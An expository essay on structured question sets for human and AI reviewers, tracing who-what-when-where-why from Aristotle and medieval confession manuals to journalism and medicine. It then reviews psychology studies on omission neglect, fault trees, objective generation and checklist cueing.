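# Structured question sets for human and AI reviewers before a decision

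## Question sets for reviewers and the origin of who, what, when, where and why

A question set is a fixed list of questions that every reviewer answers before deciding on a given kind of case. Publishers use such lists for manuscripts, research funders for grant applications, and software teams for proposed changes to a program. Language models now also review essays, code and other models' output against written questions, and people use question sets to check what AI models produce. The purpose is much the same in each case. A reviewer tends to judge from what is on the page without noticing what is missing, and a question written in advance can point to the gap.

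The best-known set is who, what, when, where and why. Most people learn these questions at school as advice for writing a news story. But the questions are about two thousand years older than the newspaper, and for most of that time people used them to judge what somebody had done.

### Terms

Suppose a small press receives a manuscript, a popular history of a shipyard, and an editor has to decide whether to publish it. The editor is the reviewer, the person or AI model that judges work or a proposal made by someone or something else. The verdict is the reviewer's overall decision, which here would be to accept the manuscript, reject it or send it back for changes. In a school, the verdict would be a grade.

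The press gives its editors a brief, a short document containing the questions. For this manuscript, the questions might be these. Who would buy the book? What is new in it? When would it have to come out to be in time for the yard's centenary? Where would it sell, apart from the town? Why should this press, rather than a larger one, publish it?

An editor who receives a blank brief has to find the answers. If an assistant or a language model has already filled in the brief, the editor has to check those answers instead, but could skip this step.

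The questions should not include the verdict. "Is the book good enough to publish?" only restates the decision, and an editor who had overlooked the centenary would overlook it again while answering. An editor could also answer all five questions fully and still hesitate, because the answers are facts and estimates about the book and do not include the press's standards for accepting one.

### Types of question

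The five questions above are open, so reviewers answer them in their own words. A closed item allows only a tick, or a yes or no, as in "Has the author cleared the rights to the photographs?" A question set made of closed items is a checklist. Closed items are quick to answer, and the answers are easy to audit and to compare between editors, but a reviewer can easily tick them without opening the file. Open questions take more work to answer, but they can bring out something that the person who wrote the list had not thought of.

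Reviewers can also use scored criteria, usually called a rubric. The editor might rate the clarity of the prose from 1 to 5, with a sentence describing each score, so that a 1 means a general reader would give up in the first chapter. The press can then average the scores across several editors or compare them with a threshold. Many forms mix all of these types. A journal's form for referees, for instance, may combine ratings, a yes-or-no item on research ethics, and an empty box for comments.

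Lists also differ in how much their author knew about the case beforehand. "When does this take effect?" is a generic question that would fit a manuscript, a building plan or a change to a payroll system. A content-specific list names the possibilities for one kind of case. For a work of local history, these might include libel of living people, unlicensed photographs and passages copied from old newspapers. For a patient who is short of breath, they would include asthma, pneumonia, heart failure and a clot in the lung.

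A content-specific list takes expertise to write, needs revision as knowledge changes, and is of little use outside its subject. A generic question applies to any subject, but the reviewer has to recall or look up the content. The five questions are open and generic, which helps explain how they spread from moral philosophy to law, the confessional and the newsroom with so little change in wording.

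### Blame, evidence and the seven circumstances

Prelli and Anderson trace the questions from Homer to the twentieth century in *A Survey of the Diverse Historical Uses of the Circumstantial Terms*. They find the first written account of the questions' use in moral judgement in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BCE. Aristotle needed to distinguish voluntary acts, which people praise or blame, from involuntary ones, which they pardon. He held that compulsion makes an act involuntary, and that ignorance of some particular fact about the act can too. A man ignorant in this way may deserve pity, whereas a man who does not know what he ought to do is simply wicked.

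Aristotle therefore listed the particulars that a person might not know: who is acting, what he is doing, what or whom he is acting on, sometimes with what instrument, to what end, and in what manner. In his examples, Merope mistook her own son for an enemy, a man let off a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked, and someone might give a person a draught to save him but kill him instead. Each was wrong about one item on the list. Aristotle added that such a mistake changes the judgement only if the person afterwards feels pain and regret. The list covers only the facts of the act, so the standard for judging it has to come from elsewhere, as it does for the editor.

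Whether "when" and "where" were on Aristotle's list depends on the translation. The one just summarised has neither. Prelli and Anderson quote another, by Sloan, which they consider precise. It renders the item about what a person acts on as a place and a time. The attribution to Aristotle is therefore secure for "who", "what" and "why", but less so for "when" and "where".

Greek speakers were asking witnesses "when" and "where" before Hermagoras, a rhetorician of the second century BCE, gave such questions a formal place in legal argument. In a model speech by the sophist Gorgias, Palamedes defends himself against Odysseus's charge of treason by demanding that Odysseus, if he saw the deed, tell the judges when, where and how he saw it. Hermagoras, whose work is known only through later writers, distinguished general questions from definite ones, which involve particular people and occasions.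 Quintilian later illustrated the difference with "Should a man marry?" and "Should Cato marry?" To argue a definite question, a speaker needs the circumstances, of which Hermagoras counted seven: who, what, when, where, why, how and by what means.

Roman handbooks show how advocates used the circumstances. Cicero recommended going repeatedly through one's own account of events and the opponent's, asking at each step why it happened this way and not another, why this man did it, why he had no helper, and why nobody knew. The anonymous *Rhetorica ad Herennium* advised speakers to account for time, motive and place in the story so that nobody could reply that the time was too short, the motive lacking or the place unsuitable. In the early sixth century, Boethius treated the circumstances as the method of rhetoric as a whole, whereas his predecessors had tied them to particular parts of a speech.

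Most of this was advice on finding something to say. Fortunatianus, a Roman rhetorician writing in about 450, came closer to what a reviewer does, which is to check someone else's account. According to Prelli and Anderson, he recommended using the seven terms to expose errors and omissions in testimony.

### Confessors

In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council required all the faithful who had reached the age of discretion to confess at least once a year to their own priest, so parish priests regularly had to judge cases and decide on penance. The council said that the priest, like a skilful physician, should inquire into "the circumstances of the sinner and the sin" before choosing his advice and remedy. Prelli and Anderson write that the council incorporated the seven circumstances into this canon, the twenty-first, but the English text in the Medieval Sourcebook's *Lateran IV* mentions circumstances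 without listing them. Manuals for confessors gave the list in a Latin verse made for memorising: *quis, quid, ubi, quibus auxiliis, cur, quomodo, quando* (who, what, where, with what help, why, how, when). Some versions added *quoties* (how often), which matters much more for a sin than for a single disputed murder, so even a generic list gained a question from the cases it was used for.

The theory came from Thomas Aquinas. In *The Circumstances of Human Acts*, a question in his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, he defined a circumstance as a condition that is outside the substance of an act but still touches it. A man is to blame for homicide itself, and doing it for money or in a sacred place adds to the blame. The value of stolen goods is a circumstance of the theft, but the fact that they belonged to someone else is not, because without it there would be no theft.

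Aquinas also considered the objection that no discipline can study the facts surrounding an act because they are infinite, a problem that writers of question sets will recognise. He replied that circumstances include only the facts that bear on the act, not those connected to it by chance. This leaves fewer facts to consider, but the judge must still decide which ones bear on the act.

Aquinas ranked "why" first among the seven circumstances, because an act is properly human in so far as a person wills it, and the will aims at an end. He put "what" second and ranked the rest by how close they were to these two. Aristotle had already given first place to the end, together with what Aquinas's text calls the things in which the operation exists. Aquinas took that phrase to mean what the person did, and rejected the reading that it meant time and place.

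### From judgement to news

People also used the questions to make decisions about the future. Thomas Wilson's *Arte of Rhetorique* (1553), an English handbook, applied the seven circumstances to advising a friend on whether to study law, which is closer to reviewing a proposal than a trial is. Wilson thought speakers should decide by the occasion whether to use all seven. A modern question set removes that choice, since every reviewer answers every question, including those that seem pointless for the case.

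American Sunday-school teachers were using the name "the Five W's" in the late nineteenth century. Henry Clay Trumbull, a leader of the Sunday-school movement, described the list as a plan for studying a Bible lesson. He complained that the questions seemed to limit the study but actually left it unlimited. If the "whom" of a lesson was Job, for example, a teacher could never finish answering the question.

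Journalists solved Trumbull's problem by keeping the answers very short. By 1913 American textbooks were teaching reporters that the opening of a news story, called the lead, should answer what, who, when, where, why and how. *Newspaper Reporting and Correspondence*, a manual by Grant Milnor Hyde from between 1909 and 1913, derives these from the questions that occur to a reader on hearing that something has happened. Answering them first suits busy readers and lets an editor short of space cut the story from the bottom. In Hyde's invented example, a single sentence reports that fire from a defective chimney destroyed John H. Jones's house at 79 Liberty Street at midnight, with a loss of $4,000 covered by insurance. If the fire breaks out during the wedding of Jones's daughter, the "when" becomes the most interesting answer and moves to the front.

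Reporters used nearly the same question words as Hermagoras, but to inform readers rather than to judge an act. Nobody has to approve or punish anything on the basis of the Liberty Street fire story. Its lead is complete when it satisfies the reader's curiosity, while a confessor's inquiry was complete when he knew enough to set a penance. The ranking of the questions also changed, since Hyde orders the answers by interest and puts the time last for an ordinary fire. For Aristotle and Aquinas, "why" meant the purpose for which a person acted, but in the fire story it means the physical cause, a chimney. "Why" could also be left out. The novelist Theodore Dreiser recalled that when he visited Joseph Pulitzer's *New York World* in search of work, cards on the walls read who, what, where, when and how.

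Cicero and Quintilian both explain how to build a believable narrative from the circumstances, but those narratives were parts of speeches to a court that would then give its verdict. People later began using the questions simply to report events. A reviewer who uses the five questions today is using them roughly as they were first used, and "why" has to mean purpose again as well as cause.

### The medical history

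Doctors use a set of questions similar to the five questions. When a patient reports a symptom, the clinician takes a history of the present illness, and medical schools teach the standard questions through mnemonics. One of these, OLDCARTS, stands for onset, location, duration, character, aggravating factors, relieving factors, timing and severity. Onset, duration and timing all cover "when", because a pain that began suddenly an hour ago and one that has come and gone for a month suggest different illnesses. Location covers "where", and character covers "what", such as whether a pain is burning, stabbing or dull. No letter covers "who", presumably because the patient is present.

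The list is more specialised than the five questions because it fits little besides symptoms, but it is generic within medicine because it names no disease. A clinician can use it for a headache or a sore knee before turning to a content-specific list of possible causes.

At least eight such mnemonics are in use, and they differ slightly. LOCATES has a letter for symptoms that accompany the main one, but OLDCARTS does not, so a student who relies on OLDCARTS has to remember separately to ask a patient with back pain about fever. In the United States, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services published reimbursement criteria that classed a history as "brief" if it covered one to three of the standard elements and "extended" if it covered four or more. Because the threshold was a count, a clinician could reach it without asking the one question that mattered for that patient.

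## Why reviewers overlook considerations they would accept as relevant

An editor who overlooks the shipyard's centenary knows the date and, if a colleague mentioned it, would agree at once that it affected when the book should come out. Psychologists have studied such lapses since the 1970s, though mostly with students judging cars, bicycles and business schools rather than with reviewers at work. In some experiments they left relevant facts out of a description to see whether anyone noticed, and in others they asked people to list their own priorities.

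### Judging from the information given

Omission neglect is the tendency to judge from the information at hand without noticing that relevant information is missing. People who have read three good things about a camera should have a milder and less confident opinion of it than people who have read a dozen. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr tested this in 1992 by giving people shorter or longer favourable descriptions of a camera. Participants with little or moderate knowledge of cameras liked it equally well and were equally confident whichever description they read. Experts were less likely to form an overly favourable opinion from a short description.

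*Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) reports three further experiments designed to find out why. In the first, 171 students had 90 seconds to read four comments about a bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame, and paint and styling, and others about its components, warranty, weight and ride. They were then asked, without the description in front of them, which attributes matter most in judging a bicycle. On average, students named 2.25 of the four attributes they had read about and only 1.23 of the four they had not, whether the comments were favourable or unfavourable. Most students had based their criteria for judging a bicycle on the description they were given. The 18 who knew most about bicycles showed no significant difference, but that is a small group to rely on.

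The second experiment used an advertisement for a compact car that mentioned its price and three good points. Students who read only this advertisement rated the car 1.29 on a scale from −4 to +4. Others also read about a second car with six different good points, so they could see what the first description had left out. They rated the first car 0.66.

In the third experiment, students divided 100 points among a car's attributes by importance before rating the car. Some received a list of the three attributes in the car's description, and others received a list of nine. Both lists included a line for "all other attributes". Students with the full list gave the three described attributes a total of 34.7 points, while students with the short list gave them 80.8. The short-list group therefore left 19.2 points for everything else, which should have received about 65, judging by the full-list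 group. The short-list group also rated the car higher, at 1.65 compared with 0.31.

Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups in either of the car experiments. These studies therefore provide stronger evidence that people judge too extremely from little information than that they are too confident in those judgments.

People can also notice a gap and fill it with a guess. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) gives the example of buyers who assume that a beautiful product will work well. A referee could make the same mistake with an elegantly written paper that includes little detail about its methods.

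Expertise, a comparison and thinking about the criteria beforehand all made people less prone to omission neglect. A press cannot quickly make its editors experts, but it can have them consider the criteria first, for example with a question set. The effect may not last, though. In *The benefits of deciding now and not later* (Hernandez, Costa Filho and colleagues, 2023), people learned what matters in a product, such as a cable television package, and then chose from incomplete descriptions either immediately or a week later. Across three experiments, those who waited noticed less of what was missing, felt more confident and were less inclined to put off the choice. An editor who studies the press's criteria at an induction day and then reads manuscripts for months is in a similar position.

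### Branches missing from a fault tree

The third car experiment followed the design of a 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein on fault trees, diagrams in which engineers sort the ways a system can fail into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how the researchers showed students a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

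Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. Their instructions said the remaining categories probably did not cover every possibility, and they too had a line for other problems. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have added its share to that line. The researchers also gave the task to professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | Share due to "other" | Share given to "other" |
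|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing share went to the remaining branches. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2% among the first group of students. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

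The shares used for comparison come from the estimates of people who saw the full tree, not from garage records. The experiment therefore shows that the estimates depended on the diagram, but not which diagram led to more accurate estimates.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people, but their figures suggest that the mechanics did a little better. The mechanics gave "other" about half of what was due, while the students with the same tree gave it less than a third. In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also more accurate with a pruned tree, although they too failed to adjust fully. Referee forms often end with an empty comments box, which is equivalent to "all other problems", but the students put too little in that category even though they had been warned that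 they might need it.

A more charitable explanation is that people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes, which would make it sensible to give "other" a small share. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this explanation, which they call credibility, against availability (causes absent from the tree do not come to mind) and ambiguity (a cause can fit more than one branch). As an example of ambiguity, if the starting-system branch is removed, people could reasonably assign a loose cable between the battery and the starter motor to the battery branch.

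Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story and had participants generate causes and sort causes into categories as separate tasks. They concluded that availability was a broad problem and that ambiguity added to it. Credibility explained none of the underestimation, even though participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree should contain.

The same doubt applies to the bicycle experiment, because speakers normally mention what is relevant, and readers may infer that something is relevant because it is mentioned. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues reply that experts would have made the same inference, but the experts did not. However, experts may have better grounds for rejecting that inference, so Russo and Kolzow's direct test is the stronger evidence.

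### Priorities that people could not list

In these experiments, someone else had made the omissions. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, instead tested how completely people could list their own objectives for a decision. In Study 1, MBA students imagined choosing a business school, as they had all recently done in reality. They wrote down every objective relevant to the choice on a page with 19 blank lines. Next they read a master list of 28 objectives, such as "availability of electives" and "geographic location", and ticked those relevant to them. They then matched their own objectives to the ticked ones and ranked their top ten.

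Sixty-two students completed the task correctly. On average, they ticked 13.6 objectives, of which they had thought of only 6.0 unaided and recognised the other 7.6 when they saw them. Their coverage, the share of the relevant considerations they had taken into account, was about 44%. They were more likely to think of the important objectives, and had thought of more than three of their top five on average. Even so, 71% had missed at least one of the five, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first.

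Lack of effort seems unlikely to fully explain why the students missed objectives. Bond and colleagues argue that if the students had not tried hard, those who wrote the fewest objectives should have recognised the most new ones, and they found no such pattern. This test is weak because a student with many priorities would tend both to write and to recognise more, which could hide the effect of low effort. Study 3 provides better evidence. Its 28 participants were looking for a summer internship at the time, had a week to think about their objectives, received a reminder halfway through and could consult other people. They still listed, on average, only 6.8 of the 14.8 objectives that they later ticked.

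Study 2 addressed a different concern, that students remembered which objectives were their own when they ranked them. The 70 executive MBA students in this study chose and ranked their top ten about a week later, when this would have been harder to remember. The result was worse than in Study 1, as about 79% had missed at least one of their top five objectives and 35% had missed the one they ranked first.

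If anything, these figures overstate how well the participants did, because participants were generous in matching their own objectives to the master list. One of them counted "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as a match for meeting senior managers.

Keeney had seen something similar in a real company, the disc-drive maker Seagate, where he began working in 1995 on the objectives of its new software business. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked specifically about customers, shareholders and society, and sent each executive a written list to correct. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, and the managers agreed that the combined list represented what the business wanted to achieve. The average executive had named 14 of the 39, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. Keeney's questions about customers and shareholders were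 the kind of prompts a question set contains, yet the executives still missed many objectives. Because he interviewed everyone with these prompts, we can't tell from this case how much they helped.

### Narrow and shallow thinking

People might miss objectives because they consider only a few kinds, or because they stop too soon within each kind. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, call the first thinking too narrowly and the second thinking too shallowly. They first had students list their objectives for buying a poster, then showed them what they had left out and asked why they had missed so many. Of 78 usable answers, 49% described narrow thinking and 36% shallow thinking. One student "got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things". But people are not very reliable at explaining their own lapses, and these students had just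 read that such lapses were common.

The researchers then returned to their 2008 data and sorted each master list into four categories. For internships, these were tangible benefits, professional skills, later job offers and psychological benefits. People listed too few objectives even in their best category, which is a sign of shallow thinking. Narrow thinking would mean that their objectives were bunched in some categories at the expense of others. To test for narrow thinking, the researchers ranked each person's categories by the number of objectives listed unaided. They then compared these numbers with those expected if a person were equally likely to think of any relevant objective, whatever its category.

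The 62 students from Study 1 listed an average of 2.60 objectives in their best-covered category, compared with an expected 1.84, and 0.58 in their worst-covered category, compared with an expected 1.36. Bond and colleagues take this as strong evidence of narrow thinking.

But the ranking itself creates much of the difference. Even a student who thought of objectives at random would, by luck, think of more in some categories than in others, and the ranking would always put the fullest category first. Suppose a student has 14 relevant objectives, in categories of three, three, four and four, and thinks of six of them at random. On average, the fullest category will contain about 2.5 of the six and the emptiest about 0.6, very close to what the real students produced. The expected figures of 1.84 and 1.36 make no allowance for this. The size of the effect depends on how each student's objectives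 were spread across the categories, but the reanalysis is much weaker evidence of narrow thinking than it looks. The finding of shallow thinking does not depend on the ranking. Better evidence of narrow thinking comes from experiments later in the same paper, in which category headings helped people list more objectives.

### Feeling well informed

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, looked for signs that people feel uneasy when a consideration is missing and found none. Such unease would help protect reviewers from overlooking things. The study had 1,261 Americans read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommend whether it should merge with another school. The control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and the arguments for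 only one side.

People who had read only one side rated the adequacy of their information and their own competence to decide as highly as the control group did. They were slightly more confident in their recommendations (71 out of 100, versus 65). About 88% of those who saw only the case for merging recommended a merger, compared with 55% of the control group and about 23% of those who saw only the case against. All the groups expected most other people to agree with them.

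Gehlbach and colleagues anticipate the objection that their finding is obvious because participants could not have known that the researchers were withholding arguments. They answer that people outside the laboratory are often in the same position. The objection has some force against the word "illusion", because taking an article at face value is hardly irrational. Even so, a reviewer's feeling of being well informed is not evidence that nothing is missing, so all the groups would probably have given the same answer to a question such as "Do you have enough information to decide?"

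Half of the people who had read one side then read the missing arguments. The researchers predicted that these readers would stick to their first recommendation, as people tend to on subjects like capital punishment. About two-thirds kept it, but enough changed their minds to bring support for merging close to the control group's. Their confidence also fell, from 71 to 67. The school was fictitious and nobody had a prior stake in it, so a reviewer who has already defended a verdict to colleagues may be less willing to change it.

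### Whether recognised items mattered beforehand

An item that someone ticks on a list may not have mattered to them before they read it. Students in the bicycle experiment named attributes as important after merely reading about them, and a master list might have the same effect. If so, some of the objectives that the MBA students seemed to have forgotten were ones they adopted only when they read the list.

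Bond and colleagues think it unlikely that participants ticked extra items to look thorough. The answers were anonymous, so participants had little reason to do this, and they would probably not have rated such items as important afterwards. They also left about half of each master list unticked. In Study 3, they rated the recognised objectives 6.8 out of 9 for importance about five days later, not far below the 7.4 they gave their own. Two objectives included for comparison scored lower, with improving communication skills at 4.7 and a bogus objective about mentoring other employees at 2.9.

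These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. The bogus objective was not on the master list, so nobody could have ticked it, and only five people had ticked the objective about communication skills. People therefore gave higher ratings to objectives they had ticked than to ones that few or none of them had, which they would have done even if the list had suggested the ticked objectives to them. A better test would have been to include some attractive but irrelevant objectives on the master list and count how many people ticked them.

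The origin of the lists is more reassuring, because other people facing the same decision had thought of these items unprompted. The internship list drew partly on what the participants had written, and Seagate's objectives came from its own executives. An executive might still have adopted a colleague's objective only on seeing it. That may have been reasonable, since people can learn from a list what is worth wanting, but the executive would not have forgotten the objective.

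Seeing the missing items can change a decision. Roughly a third of the people who read the missing arguments about the school changed their recommendation. Bond and colleagues have no comparable result, and they acknowledge that they offer no direct evidence that missed objectives lead to worse decisions.

Reviewers' omissions are often easier to check than students' priorities. If an author has not cleared the rights to the photographs, this matters to the press regardless of how the editor feels when reading the question. A researcher can also plant such a fault in a manuscript and count how many reviewers find it.

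## How a question brings a missing consideration to mind, and how a list can hide one

When the editor overlooked the date of the shipyard's centenary, it was still in memory, but the editor could not retrieve it at that moment. Memory researchers would call the date available but not accessible. Retrieval depends partly on cues, which are the words, places and thoughts present when someone tries to remember. A question on a form can be a cue. An editor who has never heard of the centenary has nothing to retrieve, so the question can help only by prompting a search.

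### Category cues

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, tested this distinction with 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. The students heard lists of 12, 24 or 48 words, with a category name before each group of words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". They knew they had to remember only the words, not the category names. In the recall test, half the students wrote in booklets with the category names printed inside, and the other half had only numbered blank lines. Both groups had learned the words the same way, so any difference in recall had to come from the cues.

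For every type of list, students recalled more words when they had the category names, although the difference was not significant for the list with just three categories. The names helped most with the list of 48 words from 48 different categories. Students with blank lines recalled about 16 words, and students with the names recalled about 35. Guessing explains little of the benefit. For one list, Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that it accounted for about 0.16 words of the 1.7-word gain.

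The names worked as category cues, which are questions or headings that name a kind of consideration without giving an example of it. They helped students recall words from more categories, but not more words from each category they reached. When categories contained two or four words, students recalled an average of 2.32 words from each category they reached, with or without the names. A heading such as "legal risks" might therefore lead an editor to a subject they would otherwise have missed, without helping them think of a second legal risk after the first.

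The experiment's conditions favoured cues because the students had heard each name with its words only minutes before. Editors, by contrast, have rarely learned what they know about shipyards under the headings on a publisher's form.

### The five questions as cues

A cue connected to many memories is less likely to bring back any particular one. Psychologists call this cue overload, and *Output order effects in autobiographical memory in old age* applies it to unspecific cue words such as "cupboard". "When" and "who" are connected to far more memories than "cupboard".

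The Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar compared the question words "who", "what", "where" and "when" as memory cues. Every day for six years he recorded these four details of an event from his life, and he later used them to test his memory. According to Mempowered's *Autobiographical memory*, "what" was the best cue, followed by "who" and "where", and "when" was the worst. Wagenaar later found that most of the difference came from how distinctive the details were. What happened usually distinguishes an event from others much better than its date does.

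Dates are also hard to recall from events. In Storms (2024), *If My Memory Serves Me Well*, another psychologist reread 24 years of his diary entries without their dates. He dated about 2% of the events exactly and was wrong by a year and a half on average. Each study had one participant, the researcher himself, so other people's results might differ.

Wagenaar's cues were also more specific than the five questions, because they were the answers to such questions. He saw a person's name, whereas a reviewer sees only "who" and has to think of the name before it can bring anything else to mind. An editor who is asked "When would the book have to come out?" may not think of the centenary. Asking "Is there an anniversary that the book could mark?" would probably remind the editor of it, but that question is of no use for most manuscripts.

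### Part-list cueing

Examples may not prompt reviewers better than category names do. When people have learned a list of words and then see some of them again, they often recall fewer of the others than people who see none. *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* (Lehmer and Bäuml, 2018) reviews the evidence for this effect, called part-list cueing. The evidence includes studies of general knowledge, which reviewers rely on heavily, as well as of recently learned words.

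In the first of two experiments in Wallner and Bäuml (2021), *Self-paced part-list cuing*, 144 students learned 24 unrelated nouns and then had two minutes to recall 12 of them from their initial letters. Students who saw the other 12 nouns at the start recalled 37% of the target words, compared with 49% for students who saw none. In the second experiment, the figures were 42% and 52%.

Lehmer and Bäuml describe three main explanations. The words on display may keep coming to mind and block the others. Silently recalling the displayed words may inhibit memory of the rest, making them harder to retrieve at all. Or the display may disrupt the order in which people had planned to recall the list. None explains every result, and Lehmer and Bäuml think that which mechanisms operate depends on how people learned the material.

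Seeing part of a list can also help people recall the rest. In one study, it reduced recall of the other words when the test came after a few minutes but improved it after 48 hours, probably because the displayed words reminded people of the situation in which they had learned the list. Reviewers often use knowledge they acquired years ago, so the harm found in short laboratory tests may not apply to them.

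The timing of cues during the test also matters. Wallner and Bäuml let a third group of students decide when to see the other nouns. They waited about 50 seconds on average, and by then had probably recalled most of what they could. They recalled about as many words as students who saw no nouns (47% and 49%), so the late cues neither helped nor harmed their recall.

A reviewer can use the displayed items themselves, whereas the experimenters gave no credit for the nouns on display. An editor who sees "libel" on a list, for example, can check the manuscript for it. A list can therefore be worth using even if it makes other faults harder to think of. Whether it is depends on how much the reviewer gains from the items on the list and loses on those left out.

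### Headings, examples and warnings

Bond and colleagues tested both headings and examples in the three experiments of their 2010 paper, where people listed their own objectives instead of memorised words. In Study 1, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. They then saw five headings, such as "personal objectives after graduating", and added an average of 4.5 more. About a week later, they rated the added objectives almost as important as the original ones (7.3 versus 7.7 out of 9). But the students also had a second chance to think, so either that or the headings could have produced the extra objectives.

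Participants in Study 2 had no second chance. The 158 MBA students who correctly completed the study listed their objectives for choosing a business school, then ticked objectives on a master list, as in the 2008 study. One group started with a blank page, another with five headings (professional and personal benefits, professional and personal costs, and "other"), and a third with four examples from the master list.

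Students with the headings listed 12.7 objectives, and students with a blank page listed 9.2. Yet each group had missed 7.9 of the objectives they later ticked. Bond and colleagues conclude that the headings made the lists more specific but no more complete. For instance, a student might have divided the cost of a degree into tuition, rent and travel, which could all match one line on the master list.

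Students who saw the examples missed 10.8 objectives, 2.9 more than students with a blank page. Three of the four examples concerned reputation or ranking, which may have kept students' attention on the school's standing. Bond and colleagues point to part-list cueing, but the scoring may also have contributed. They do not say whether students counted the printed examples as their own when they compared their lists with the master list. Students with a blank page thought of 2.24 of those four objectives unaided, so if students in the examples group did not count them, this could explain up to about 2.2 of the 2.9 additional misses. If they did count them, the examples did more harm than the difference of 2.9 indicates.

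In Study 3, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.39 objectives for choosing an internship and then received one of six instructions for adding more. The simplest was to review the list and add anything missing. The other five began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more with more thought.

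| Instruction | Objectives added, on average | Students who added at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add any missed | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81.4% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |

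Students added about five times as many objectives with the warning as with the plain request. Headings raised the average by another 0.8, but this difference was not significant. Students added more objectives when given higher targets, although those asked for nine still added fewer than five on average. The added objectives were about as important to the students as the original ones.

These figures may exaggerate how much coverage improved. Bond and colleagues report how many objectives each group added in Study 3, but not how many each group still missed, and in Study 2 the longer lists were no more complete.

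The empty comments box at the end of a referee form is much like the plain request to review. A press could instead tell its editors that reviewers usually miss a good deal and ask them for three more points. However, an editor who has to find nine more faults in a sound manuscript may pad the report with trivial ones. The students did not face this risk, since an unnecessary objective does a student no harm.

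Bond and colleagues recommend that people first write their own list, then try to double it, and look at a ready-made list only at the end. In a group, each member should do this alone before any discussion. Memory research supports working alone first. Lehmer and Bäuml report that people who recall a list together usually remember less than the same number of people whose separate answers are combined, possibly because hearing other people's answers, like seeing part-list cues, makes the remaining items harder to recall.

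### What this means for generic questions

The five questions are category cues, so they are less likely than examples to fix a reviewer's attention on a few possibilities. But Studies 2 and 3 provide little evidence that such cues improve coverage by themselves. Some of the benefit of a question set may come simply from making the reviewer go through the case again.

A set of headings can also be incomplete. In the car experiment, the branches of the fault tree were headings, and students gave far too little weight to the branches the researchers had removed. No group worked without a tree, so the experiment does not show whether an incomplete tree is worse than none.

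### Lists with and without the right answer

*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) compared a generic prompt with a content-specific list. In Berlin, 90 fourth-year medical students each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. For each patient, they watched a 30-second video of an actor, chose from 30 tests on a computer, interpreted the results and gave a diagnosis with a confidence rating.

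The control group of 30 students gave only a final diagnosis. Another 31 received a generic prompt to write down every diagnosis they considered and then rank them. The remaining 29 received the same prompt and a list of 17 possible diagnoses. The list had two versions, each containing the right diagnosis for three of the patients and omitting it for the other three. The researchers told the students that the right diagnosis might not be on the list.

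| Aid | Accuracy of final diagnosis | Right diagnosis among those written down | Time per patient (min:s) | Confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | Not applicable | 2:59 | 59 |
| Generic prompt | 0.53 | 0.69 | 3:28 | 65 |
| Prompt and list with the right diagnosis | 0.75 | 0.89 | 3:52 | 73 |
| Prompt and list without it | 0.43 | 0.66 | 4:20 | 68 |

Accuracy rose significantly only when the list contained the right diagnosis; the generic prompt produced a small, non-significant gain. Students with the prompt wrote down fewer than four diagnoses per patient on average, which Kämmer and colleagues note is about as many as people considered without a prompt in earlier studies. Some students may also not have known enough to recognise the harder conditions, and a generic prompt, unlike a list, cannot supply a diagnosis that a student has never learned.

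The drop from 0.49 to 0.43 was not statistically significant either. After adjustment for case difficulty, the estimated effect of a list without the right diagnosis was a loss of 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 9, so the list may have done no harm.

If the incomplete list did do harm, part-list cueing is probably not the main reason. Students whose list lacked the right diagnosis still wrote it down for 66% of patients, compared with 69% for students with only the prompt. But their final diagnosis was right for only 43% of patients, compared with 53% for the prompt-only students. They seem to have thought of the right diagnosis about as often but chosen it less often, perhaps because they trusted the printed diagnoses more than their own. The researchers did not test this comparison, so it is only suggestive.

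Students with a list took 53 seconds longer per patient than the control group when the list contained the right diagnosis, and 81 seconds longer when it did not. They did not use the extra time to order more tests. With either kind of list, they were significantly more confident than the control group. When the right diagnosis was missing, they rated their confidence at 68, compared with 59 in the control group, but were no more accurate. A supervisor could easily mistake that confidence for a sign that the list had helped.

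### When an incomplete list is worth using

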